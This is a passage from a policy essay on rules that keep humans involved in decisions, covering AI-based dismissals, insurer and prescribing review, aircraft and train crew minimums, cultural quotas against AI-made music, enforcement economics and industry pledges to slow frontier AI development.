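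The consequences differ too. In Europe an automated dismissal is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. In California an uncorroborated automated dismissal can cost the company $500 and perhaps lead to the driver's reinstatement. In Colorado the dismissal can stand, but the driver can ask for a person to reconsider it.

The presumption in Colorado wouldn't apply if the manager made a decision before opening the score. Software could reliably record that order, so a rule requiring people to commit to a judgement before they saw the AI's would be easier to check than most. But the manager would then have to do all the work that the score was supposed to save.

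### Doctors' decisions

Colorado's law would largely not apply to health insurers, because it exempts most organisations covered by federal health privacy rules except when they act as employers. Other states regulate insurers directly, including Illinois and California, as described earlier. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to individually review every denial based on medical necessity. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The word "individually" should rule out signing denials in batches, as Cigna's doctors did. It also prevents an insurer from having a doctor approve a general policy and letting AI apply it. But the law sets no minimum review time, so its effect still depends on whether the director reads the file.

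Utah is moving in the other direction. In October 2026 it began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne creams and gels from a short list to new patients. Physicians check its prescriptions less closely at each stage as it handles more cases. In a hypothetical version, a physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the decisions for the next 400 afterward, and then check a weekly sample.

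A first stage of that length would be too short to detect rare mistakes. If the system made a serious error with one patient in 100, there would be a 37% chance of no such error among the first 100 patients. Over 500 patients that chance falls below 1%, but for an error that affects one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing none is still about 61%. These figures also assume that the physicians notice every error. The weekly samples would therefore matter more than the initial approvals if they were large enough.

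A schedule like this does not help patients who would prefer a doctor's decision even after the AI has proved reliable. It would also affect competition differently from a permanent mandate. If a state applied the schedule in this example to every company, each would have to pay for checks on its first 500 patients, but the cost per patient would be much lower for a company with a million patients than for one with a thousand.

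## Minimum crews for aircraft and trains

A minimum crew rule requires less than the review laws do, because it sets how many people must be on board and mostly leaves open what they decide. This makes it the easiest form of human involvement to check. An inspector can count the crew on a train but can't see whether a doctor thought about a claim. Inspectors can also check crew lists afterwards, and a union that wants to keep the second job will readily report a missing crew member.

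The number of crew members on board doesn't show what they are doing. In October 2009, a Northwest Airlines jet flew about 150 miles past its destination, Minneapolis, with two qualified pilots in the cockpit. They told investigators they had been busy with their laptops.

The second person a rule requires may also be unable to do the job. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then recommended that airlines keep two people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot went to the toilet, a flight attendant who couldn't fly the aircraft came in. German airlines dropped the practice in 2017, after concluding that it didn't make flights safer and that it meant opening the cockpit door more often.

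### The third seat in the cockpit

Large airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who sat behind the two pilots and managed the engines and fuel. The *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) dates the general US requirement to 1948 and says it applied to any airliner with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. Weight is easy to check but is a poor measure of cockpit workload. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload test, which required manufacturers to show that the crew they proposed was large enough. The FAA approved the DC-9 for a crew of two that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967.

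Airlines still had to settle crew size with their pilots, and the results differed for the same aircraft. Arbitrators required a third crew member on United's 737s in 1970. A year later they let Aloha, which flew in good weather and light traffic, use two. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike in 1977 when the company cut its crews to two, and conceded in 1979. By then United and Western were the only US airlines that still paid for a third crew member on the 737.

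The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) wanted three-person crews in the next generation of jets too. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*, an agreement with the union to appoint a task force averted a walkout in March 1981. The task force's three members, a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an air force general, had 120 days to decide whether two people were enough.

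Investigators listed the crew as a cause or factor in 74 of 230 accidents involving US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980.

| Crew-related accidents | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| Per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| Per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews look safer when accidents are counted per departure, and three-person crews look safer when they are counted per flight hour. The results differ because aircraft with three-person crews made longer flights, about 1.8 hours on average compared with 0.9. The task force preferred to count departures because most accidents happen near airports, and by that measure the difference was not statistically significant. The accident files didn't help, because none of the investigations had considered crew size.

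ALPA argued that a third person watching for other aircraft helped to avoid collisions. The task force looked at near misses reported by three-person crews who had noticed the other aircraft in time to take evasive action. The third person saw it first in 37% of these cases. That is about what one would expect with three people looking out of the window, and it doesn't show that the other two would have missed the aircraft.

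McLucas and colleagues concluded that two people could fly the new jets safely and that safety didn't justify a third. ALPA's account, *Aviation's Safeguard*, emphasises that testing had proved the two-person crew safe before the union changed its position. The third seat then gradually disappeared as airlines retired the aircraft with one.

### One pilot in the cruise

Manufacturers and some airlines now want to reduce crews further. Under extended minimum crew operations, two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested. Under single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly the whole flight alone. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus and Cathay Pacific hoped to introduce extended minimum crew operations on the A350 by 2025 and to cut the number of pilots on long flights from four to two. In 2022 more than 40 countries asked the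 United Nations' aviation body to help prepare for flights with one pilot. EASA says it studied the idea because of the industry's needs and possible gains in safety and efficiency.

The savings depend on the length of the flight. If a pilot costs $200 an hour, removing two of the four pilots from a 14-hour flight saves $5,600, or about $19 for each of 300 passengers. On a two-hour flight the cruise arrangement saves nothing, because both pilots are needed for takeoff and landing. The bank UBS estimated in 2017 that airlines could save about $35 billion a year by flying with no pilots, so going from two to one would save a good deal less.

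EASA published the results of its study, by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, in June 2025. African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes the main conclusion, that nobody can currently demonstrate an "equivalent level of safety" with one pilot at the controls during cruise. The study found that current cockpits can't make up for what the second pilot does, but it didn't report a measured increase in danger. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the main risks as incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the loss of cross-checking.

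EASA stopped work on new rules. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, EASA will reconsider only after manufacturers develop and test a "smart cockpit" that manages workload, monitors the pilot's health, detects security threats and has an autonomous backup. Airbus was expected to continue its research. At the end of 2026, two pilots remain the minimum for large airliners in Europe and the United States.

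Pilots' unions welcomed the decision, but some of their evidence doesn't address whether a plane needs two pilots. Cleared to Dream, a site that presents the US pilots' case, estimates that 99.9994% of malfunctions end without an accident when pilots intervene. This is a good argument for having a pilot, but it doesn't show how often one pilot would have managed as well as two. ALPA cites more relevant research, in which two-person crews kept to their flight path better than reduced or single crews.

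### Full-crew laws

Disputes over crew size on American railways are older than airlines. In the early twentieth century many states passed full-crew laws, which set the minimum number of people on a train. Arkansas required an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen on long freight trains. The fireman tended the boiler fire, a job that diesel locomotives eliminated. By the 1950s railways were accusing the unions of "featherbedding", or making employers pay for unnecessary work. The unions replied that the fireman was also a second lookout.

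Congress sent the national dispute to arbitration in 1963. The arbitrators let railways abolish about 90% of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in rail yards, mostly as the men who held them left. Some states still required larger crews by law. Voters repealed California's law in 1964 and Washington's in 1966. Railways challenged the Arkansas laws, and a federal court struck them down because it found that the extra men made no substantial difference to safety.

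The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1968, in *Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific Railroad*. The evidence on safety conflicted, and the Court held that legislators should weigh it against the cost, without finding that the men were needed on the trains. The ruling left states free to keep a crew law on weak evidence or to repeal it.

### The two-person train

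Train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The two are usually an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who manages the train and deals with anything unusual. In July 2013, an oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the fires and explosions killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, withdrew it in 2019 and issued a new version in April 2024.

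The 2024 rule has large exceptions. Smaller railways may run one-person trains after notifying the FRA, but may carry hazardous materials this way only if they had already done so for two years. The largest railways need approval and must show that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two. One-person trains must also have an alerter, a device that sounds an alarm and then applies the brakes if the engineer stops responding.

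Six railways and two trade associations challenged the rule in court. The Eleventh Circuit upheld it by two votes to one in August 2026, and it remains in force. Administrations of both parties have supported it. Biden's issued the rule, and Trump's defended it in court, which the engineers' union BLET welcomed. NTU, a taxpayers' group that supported the railways, objects in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that Congress had declined to set a minimum and that one-person crews have a safe record.

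There is little evidence that one-person train crews are either more or less safe than larger ones. The FRA said in 2016, and again in 2019, that it had no reliable statistics on the question. Canadian investigators couldn't conclude that crew size had contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster. In 2024 the FRA noted that the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022, but most trains had at least two people on board, so one-person crews can hardly explain the rise.

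The agency's better evidence was about what the second person does. The agency listed eight safety functions of a conductor that automatic train control doesn't perform. A former engineer described his conductor running out onto the nose of the locomotive to warn a child who hadn't reacted to the horn. Such accounts show that a second person can save a life, but not how often, or whether a second person sometimes distracts the first.

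Collecting more data on one-person trains wouldn't soon show whether they are as safe as trains with two-person crews. Suppose two-person crews have one catastrophic accident per million trips. To be 95% confident that one-person crews do no worse, a railway would need about three million trips without such an accident. At ten trains a day, that would take more than 800 years. At the same rate, the two-year record that exempts a small railway carrying hazardous materials would cover 7,300 trips, which could rule out only a risk above about one in 2,400 per trip.

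The rule also shows that a minimum crew size can leave open where the crew must be. As far as the court could tell, the second person doesn't have to be in the cab with the engineer. A conductor elsewhere on the train can still set a hand brake or talk to firefighters, but can't see that the engineer has missed a signal.

### Trucks with nobody on board

If a crew rule covers every railway, none can undercut the others by dropping the second crew member, so they can all pass much of that person's wage on to their customers. Airlines can do the same with the second pilot's pay. But freight customers can also use trucks, which the rule doesn't cover. According to a study the railways gave the US Federal Railroad Administration, automation could give trucking an advantage in labour costs.

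Suppose a crew member costs $600 for a day's run. On a train with 200 containers, the second person adds $3 per container, while a driverless truck saves $600 on its single container. Letting the train run with one person would therefore recover very little of the cost advantage it had lost to driverless trucks. On a local railway's ten-wagon train, the second person adds $60 per wagon, which is a reason to exempt small railways. The rule also makes long trains more attractive because they spread the second wage over more freight, although the FRA cited growing train length as one reason for caution.

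At the same wage, a railway that ran 1,000 trains a day would still spend $219 million a year on second crew members. The FRA estimated that the whole rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, because it counted mainly the cost of obtaining and keeping exceptions and left out the wages that railways might otherwise have saved. The dissenting judge thought this omission was reason enough to strike down the rule. The majority answered that railways could still save those wages if they showed that a one-person crew was safe.

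Lawmakers could instead require a person in the truck. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required one in self-driving vehicles over about 10,000 pounds, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorisation for driverless trucks, but not to put anyone on board. In Congress, the AMERICA DRIVES Act, introduced in July 2025, would override state laws that require a person on board.

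Aurora, a self-driving truck company, began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with an empty cab in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer asked for one, but said the observer wouldn't drive. This arrangement would have satisfied a law that required only a person on board, and complying with such a law would have cost Aurora about as much as employing a driver.

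### How a crew rule ends

When the evidence is this thin, the outcome depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. In 2019 the FRA declined to require a second crew member because nobody had shown that one-person crews were less safe. In 2024, with hardly any change in the research it relied on, it required a second crew member unless a railway could show that a one-person crew was as safe.

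The burden of proof should start with whoever wants to remove a crew member. Railways and aircraft manufacturers have most of the data and can run trials, and removing someone by mistake could kill people, whereas the cost of waiting too long is extra wages. But they need a test that they could in principle pass. The railways called the FRA's standard "virtually impossible to satisfy in practice". The court found no support for this, but the arithmetic above suggests the railways would be right if the FRA demanded proof from accident records alone. A fairer test would allow evidence from simulations, trials and records of minor errors, with the required results set in advance.

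A minimum-crew rule would also have to specify what new trains are compared with. Suppose two-person trains now have ten serious accidents in a given number of miles. With better automation, they would have four, and one-person trains would have five. A rule that compares new trains with today's would allow railroads to remove the second person, since accidents would still fall by half. If the rule instead compares them with the safest available crew, railroads would have to keep the second person as long as that person prevented any accidents, however much it cost.

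If automated aircraft and trains become safer without a crew than with one, those who want to keep the crew should have to justify it. They could no longer appeal to safety. They might still want to protect jobs, or simply prefer a human pilot, but they would have to persuade passengers to accept more accidents as well as higher fares.

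## Quotas and reserved places for human-made culture

A quota reserves a share of airtime, screen days or jobs for one kind of work and lets competitors do as they like with the rest. It is less demanding than a two-person rule for railways, which requires a second person on every train it covers. Many countries use quotas to protect local songs and films from American and British ones. A radio station that alone played more local music than its listeners wanted would lose some of them to its rivals, so a quota requires every station to play it. Quotas could also keep a place for work made by people as AI-made songs and films become cheaper.

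### French songs on the radio

*The CSA Sanctions Eight Radio Stations* (Blocman, 1999) describes France's 1994 rule that at least 40% of the songs a station plays between 6.30 a.m. and 10.30 p.m. must be in French. At least half of those must come from new artists or be new releases. Some stations now have higher or lower quotas. The Centre national de la musique's *Méthodologie et obligations de diffusion* (2025) defines a song as French if more than half its length is in French, which makes compliance easy to measure.

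Kyle and Niu (2017), in *Strategic responses to cultural quotas*, studied 34 radio stations between 2013 and 2016. Most fell short of their quotas, and the regulator's sanctions were mild. Even so, stations played about 1.5 minutes more French music per quarter-hour when the quota applied than when it didn't, compared with an overall average of 3.1 minutes. This may overstate the effect, since stations could save English songs for hours when the quota didn't apply.

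Stations also played about 10% less French music when their audiences were largest. Suppose a station has 300,000 listeners for four peak hours and 100,000 for the other twelve. If it played 40% French music overall but none during the peak, French songs would get only about 27% of the listening. With the 10% reduction that Kyle and Niu found, they would still get about 39%. This evasion was therefore fairly minor in France. It may be worse in Australia, where the record industry's association, ARIA, complains that stations play most of their Australian music after 10 p.m. (*ACMA decision on commercial radio Australian music quotas*, 2026). The regulator left the quotas unchanged.

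French stations also made compliance easier by repeating a few hits. Legrand Network (2014) cites a record industry estimate that ten songs made up two-thirds of the French-language plays on youth stations. Parliament responded in 2016 with a rule that if a station's ten most-played French songs account for more than half its French plays, the excess doesn't count toward the quota. Suppose a station plays 250 songs a day, 100 of them in French, and gives 70 of those 100 plays to ten hits. Twenty plays don't count, so its official share falls from 40% to 32%.

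French-language stations in Canada must play 65% French songs, but medleys create a loophole. According to evidence published on openparliament.ca, several songs joined without a break count as one, and stations use this only for songs in English. Regulators can close such loopholes, but each new rule requires a new measurement.

### Korean films and European catalogues

One of South Korea's two kinds of film quota, in force from 1966, allowed one foreign film for every three Korean ones. Parc (2016), in *The effects of protection in cultural industries*, reports that this kept foreign films to roughly a quarter of those shown, but that they accounted for an average of 62% of ticket sales between 1965 and 1986. Producers made cheap Korean films, known as "quota quickies", to earn the right to import a foreign hit.

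After the import quota ended in 1986, the main protection was a screen quota, which required cinemas to show Korean films on 146 days a year. The government halved this to 73 days in July 2006. D'Sa (2006), in *South Korea’s Screen Quota Slashed in Half*, attributes the cut to American pressure in trade talks. Korean films' share of tickets still rose that year, from 57.8% to 63.8%, according to HanCinema's *Korean films take 60% share* (2007). By 2009 their share had fallen to 48.8%.

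Parc argues that the cut didn't cause the slump, partly because audiences for foreign films stayed almost flat from 2008. But that starting date leaves out the first year and a half after the cut. Korean films sold about 98 million tickets in 2006 and 76 million in 2009, and their market shares in those years imply that foreign films gained roughly 25 million. Parc's stronger evidence is that Korean producers kept making as many films as before, and that their audiences later recovered while the quota stayed at 73 days. But investment did fall in 2007, and Parc suggests that investors were avoiding risk in a changing market. The cut may have frightened them even if cinemas would have shown the films anyway. The industry clearly didn't need the larger quota to succeed later, but keeping it might have made the years after 2006 easier.

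The European Union requires video streaming services to ensure that at least 30% of the titles in their catalogues are European and to give these works prominence. The prominence requirement matters because a service can meet the quota with cheap old films that few people watch. France has no such quota for music streaming, and the country's regulator, Arcom, found in *Listen to streaming music* that Spotify's most popular playlists consisted mainly of songs in English.

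### Jobs that earn points

Canada decides whether a film or programme is Canadian largely by who made it. Under the long-standing system, a production normally needs six points out of ten. It gets two for a Canadian director, two for a Canadian writer, and one each for other jobs held by Canadians, such as composer and editor.

Canada's broadcasting regulator, CRTC (2025), decided that people should fill these jobs, though they may use AI as a tool. A weather broadcaster had argued that AI content, including its AI-assisted presenter, should count as Canadian when Canadian staff produced it. A technology industry group said that working out the nationality of AI output was impractical. The regulator avoided that problem by considering the nationality of the person doing the job.

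The regulator also replaced the minimum of six points with 60% of the points, to help small productions that don't have every job. This could let a producer qualify by replacing foreign workers with AI. Suppose Canadians earn five points out of ten on a drama and foreigners do the rest of the jobs, so it fails. If the producer replaced a foreign composer and a foreign editor with AI, and the regulator treated those jobs as vacant, the drama would have five points out of eight, or 62.5%, and would pass. The regulator's insistence on people suggests that it wouldn't allow this, but the rule needs to exclude it explicitly. The new criteria apply only once regulations bring them into force, and Fasken's *Canadian broadcasting regulation in 2025 and implications for the year ahead* (2026) notes that the film tax credit still used the old system.

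Hollywood's writers and actors won protections in their contracts after striking in 2023. Under the writers' three-year agreement, AI could not be an author and its output did not count as source material. This protected writers' pay, because a writer who adapts existing material can earn less than one who writes an original script. Studios couldn't make writers use AI, but writers could use it if the studio agreed. The contract also set a minimum number of writers, from three for a short series to six for a season of 13 or more episodes, unless one writer had written every script.

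The actors' contract required a studio to get an actor's consent before using a digital replica of them. If the studio made the replica during filming and used it in place of the actor, it generally had to pay the actor for the days they would otherwise have worked. Like the tax in the two-firm game, this removed much of the saving without banning the technology. For a wholly synthetic performer, the studio mainly had to notify the union and bargain over payment. Both contracts covered all the major studios, so none could undercut the others, but they didn't bind a producer who worked without union members.

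### Charts, streaming services and prizes

In July 2026 the record industry's worldwide body, IFPI (2026), began applying common rules on AI to the charts it runs, in countries such as Brazil, Mexico, Egypt, South Africa and Indonesia. A recording developed with generative AI qualifies only if it is "substantially human made", the AI service is lawful and authorised, and nobody appears to have manipulated its streams. IFPI is working with its national groups to extend the rules to more than 20 other charts. Unlike a radio quota, these rules cover every place on the chart, but they don't restrict what people can listen to.

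Australia adopted the rules in August. The Australian Recording Industry Association can remove a recording from the chart retrospectively and take back a number-one award, and artists can contest its decision with evidence (ARIA, 2026). Similarly, AI can't be the "sole or central element" of an entry for the association's prizes (The Music, 2026). The Grammy Awards have excluded works with no human authorship since 2023.

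The French streaming service Deezer accepts AI-made tracks but doesn't recommend them or put them on its editorial playlists. In July 2026 it announced that it would remove those used for streaming fraud and those nobody had played for at least six months. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the service received about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June, more than half of all uploads on peak days. AI-generated tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. A quota reserving half of all streams for human-made music would therefore already have been met, although the same quota for uploads would have been broken on some days.

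Deezer attributes the low figure partly to its own restrictions, so that figure isn't evidence that listeners reject AI music. Elsewhere, AI-made singers routinely rank among the most-streamed country artists, according to an AFP caption in the Inquirer's *Music industry launches AI-generated content labels* (2026). Many respondents to a survey Deezer commissioned evidently care who made a song even when they can't hear the difference. In a blind test, 97% couldn't tell AI-made songs from a human one, but 80% wanted labels on fully AI-generated music.

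### Copyright for human authors

Copyright law gives companies a reason to employ people, though it doesn't require them to. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with the US Copyright Office, naming his AI system as the author. The office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* because the Copyright Act requires a human author.

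Denying copyright to works with no human author acts as an indirect mandate. If a studio let AI create an entire film, it would save on wages, but rivals could copy the film and sell it themselves. That threat is serious for a film that should earn money for decades, but it hardly matters for an advert that runs for a week or for background music in a shop, so copyright does least to keep people employed in those kinds of work.

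The rule also gives someone outside the government a strong reason to investigate, which few quota rules do. A company accused of copying a song can defend itself by showing that no person wrote the song, and a court can order the owner to produce drafts and other records. But the court in Thaler's case didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute, because Thaler had claimed no human author. The Copyright Office protects the parts a person has written or creatively arranged, but generally considers prompts alone insufficient. So a studio might get useful protection by having one employee revise an AI-written script.

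### How much of a song is human

Older quotas rely on verifiable facts, such as a composer's nationality or how much of a song is sung in French. The human share of a song has no comparable measure. For example, a musician might write the chorus, ask AI for twenty possible verses, choose one and change half the words.

Software can recognise some AI-made recordings because the models leave traces in the audio that people seldom hear. Deezer says its detector misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000. If AI and people each supplied 90,000 tracks a day, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. That is accurate enough to enforce a rule against fully AI-generated recordings, at least until the models stop leaving these traces.

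AI detectors can't tell who wrote a song. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), an opinion piece by the former professional composer Steve Canfield, points out that a chord progression doesn't show where it came from. In January, Sweden's chart excluded a song by an AI artist called Jacub, judging it to be mainly AI-generated. The team behind the song replied that human songwriters and producers had directed the work, a claim no detector could confirm or refute.

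The industry's voluntary labels, announced in July 2026, don't cover lyrics or composition. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Music Is Already Here* explains that "AI-generated" means a recording whose main creative elements, including its lead vocals, came from AI. Australia's chart uses the same definitions. The societies that collect songwriters' royalties in the United States and Canada instead consider who wrote the song, and refuse to register only songs made entirely by AI. A song written by a person but performed by AI can therefore be labelled "AI-generated" and still be registered.

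| Who does what | Industry label | Australian chart | Songwriters' societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes and performs everything | AI-generated | Excluded | Refused |
| A person writes the song, AI sings the lead | AI-generated | Probably excluded | Accepted |
| AI writes the words and music, people perform them | None required | Unclear | Refused |

A songwriter who can't sing may therefore lose a chart place for using an AI voice, while a band that performs an AI's song could keep its place by not disclosing that AI wrote it. Apple Music has a separate tag for AI-generated composition, but record labels and distributors supply the tags themselves, according to MusicRadar's *We believe labels and distributors must take an active role in reporting*. Session recordings and dated drafts would be better evidence, though AI could produce convincing drafts. A rule requiring only that a named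 person sing the lead would be much easier to enforce, but it would protect singers and not songwriters.

### Whom the quotas protect

Critics argue that quotas mainly help companies and artists who are already successful. If stations meet a quota with ten hits, most of the extra royalties go to the people who made those hits. *Diffusion musicale en radio (quotas)* (2015), published by Belgium's French-language broadcasting regulator, the CSA, records a similar complaint that quotas can favour producers without making room for new talent. Kyle and Niu also cite a theoretical argument that stations under a quota repeat popular local songs and drop less popular kinds of music.

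The new chart rules invite the same suspicion. Sony, Universal and Warner were among the companies that proposed them, and the requirement to use an authorised AI service favours companies that own or can license large catalogues. The rules could exclude a singer who wrote and performed nearly all of a song but used an unlicensed tool. The requirement protects payment for recordings used to train AI, which may be fair to the artists who made them, but it has little to do with how much of the new song is human-made.

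Defenders can reply that a rule may be worth having even if established companies profit from it, just as children benefited from factory laws that also suited the owners of steam mills. A quota can also reserve places for newcomers, as France's does. In another model that Kyle and Niu describe, a mild quota leads record companies to sign more local bands because stations need more songs to choose from.

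That reply works better for radio than for charts. A beginner who used to earn a living from jingles and background music gains little from a rule about the most popular songs. A quota on commissioned music would help more, since it would reserve paid work for people who don't yet have an audience. But it would be harder to enforce, because many buyers don't care who wrote the music and would rather pay less.

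## Who gains by breaking the rule, and how it is enforced

In the two-firm game, a firm that secretly delegates while its rival keeps people gets 5 instead of 2, a gain of 3 (c + s − v). A fine deters the firm only if its amount multiplied by the chance of paying it is more than 3. If inspectors have a one-in-ten chance of catching a violator each year, the fine must exceed 30, because a firm that broke the rule every year would gain 30 over the ten years it would take, on average, to be caught.

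A fine of 30 is fifteen times what each firm gets in a year under the rule. Some firms couldn't pay it, and a firm with assets of 15 has no more reason to fear a fine of 30 than a fine of 15. Better detection avoids this problem. If inspectors caught half of all violators, a fine of just over 6 would be enough.

| Absolute cost c | Gain from breaking the rule | Fine needed if inspectors catch 10% | Share they must catch if the fine is 30 |
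|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | over 30 | over 10% |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | over 45 | over 15% |
| 7 | 6 | over 60 | over 20% |

As AI improves, c rises and the benefit of the rule shrinks. A fixed fine then needs more inspection to deter violations, but there is less reason to pay for that inspection.

### A $500 penalty

California's SB 947 requires a person to corroborate a dismissal based mainly on software, and sets a penalty of $500 per violation. Suppose the review takes two hours of a manager's time at $60 an hour, so an employer saves $120 by skipping it. The penalty then deters the employer only if the chance of paying it is above 24%. If the review cost $480, the chance would have to be above 96%, and if it cost more than $500, the penalty would not deter the employer even if it were certain. A legislature that demands a more careful review therefore has to raise the penalty too.

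The penalty also deters large employers more than small ones. Suppose each dismissal without a review has a one-in-a-thousand chance of prompting an investigation, which uncovers every review the employer skipped that year. An employer that skips 1,000 reviews has a 63% chance of an investigation, well above 24%, while one that skips 20 has a 2% chance.

Lawsuits could make up for a low fine. The June committee analysis on CalMatters describes a draft with the same $500 penalty that also let workers sue for damages, including punitive damages, and for lawyers' fees. If one in fifty improperly dismissed workers won $20,000, the expected cost of each skipped review would be $400, more than three times the assumed saving. But the final version left enforcement to the labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo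 Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). Enforcement therefore depends on public budgets. The committee analysis estimates that administration would cost the state at least millions of dollars a year.

Losing a licence can cost a company more than any fine, since an insurer or an airline can't operate without one. A doctor who signs refusals without reading them might also fear losing their own. But a penalty that severe can discourage people from reporting violations, as it did among resident doctors in US hospitals.

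Reputation can help enforce the rule if customers find out about a violation and care. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) recounts that a lawyer for Amazon wrote in a 2018 letter that its system automatically generated dismissals for low productivity "without input from supervisors". The letter became public in 2019. Amazon denied that it dismissed workers automatically and said supervisors could override the system. It kept measuring workers' idle time, but sustained criticism led to a small change in 2021, when it announced that it would average that time over a longer period.

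### Who can see a violation

Each possible enforcer sees a different part of what a company does.

| Enforcer | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | Records and timings for every case | Too few of them to visit often |
| People affected | The result of their own case | They may not know that software decided it |
| Rivals | Prices, speed and perhaps staff numbers | They can't see inside the company |
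| Unions | Reviewers' numbers and workloads | They may give up the rule in a negotiation |
| Whistleblowers | Whether anyone reads the files | They risk their jobs |

A patient whose insurer refuses a claim gets the same letter whether or not a doctor read the file, so a right to sue works best with a duty to disclose how the company made the decision. An average review time of 1.2 seconds shows up only in records of many cases, which inspectors can demand but patients usually can't. Reporters learned how Cigna refused claims partly from its former executives.

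Rivals have the strongest financial motive to complain, since in the game an honest firm loses 5 to a violator. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that member states may let companies sue competitors for breaching the GDPR. But a company that breaks the rule itself is unlikely to ask a court to look at how its industry makes decisions.

Unions can watch a workplace all year, but their interests don't always match the purpose of the rule. CDF Labor Law notes that a union contract can waive SB 947 if it does so expressly, sets wages and working conditions, and includes certain protections from AI oversight. In exchange for the waiver, a union might get its members something better, or it might accept higher pay and let software decide who is dismissed.

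Few fines under Article 22 of the GDPR are known, though there is no complete count because national authorities don't have to publish every fine. In 2021, Italy's regulator fined two food delivery companies, Foodinho (€2.6 million) and Deliveroo (€2.5 million), for breaches that included Article 22. Berlin's regulator fined a bank €300,000 in 2023 for failing to explain an automated refusal of a credit card. Uber is now appealing a fine of about €825 million, more than 300 times as large as either Italian fine.

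One huge fine may frighten other large companies more than a dozen small fines would. But this one came eight years after the conduct began, and a company that discounts future costs by 10% a year would value a fine eight years away at less than half its amount. Colorado's 60-day correction period also weakens its penalty, because a company can usually skip reviews until the attorney general writes to it, then comply without paying anything.

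### Pledges and the race to build AI

A firm that breaks a voluntary pledge still gains 3 and pays no fine. The pledge can hold if breaking it would damage a firm's reputation enough, or if the firms value restraint so much that they would practise it alone. Otherwise, a firm that sincerely wants restraint has good reason to ask for a law. California's Chamber of Commerce, by contrast, opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Employers who place little value on human review have nothing to gain from a rule that forces it on their rivals too.

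In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed partly because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. A company that privately wants to slow down can't count on its rivals wanting the same until they say so.

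In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', but common limits on the rate of progress would need the rest of the industry. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination were legally difficult without government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since an agreement between rivals to release products more slowly can look like a cartel.

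Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September, AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* that President Trump called it "morally binding". In early December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after the first essay. They quote Amodei's answer from a second essay: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

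By then Anthropic had also slowed down somewhat on its own. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

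Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay, during which Anthropic's other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. It estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to impose on all frontier companies, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both papers' estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't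 independent.

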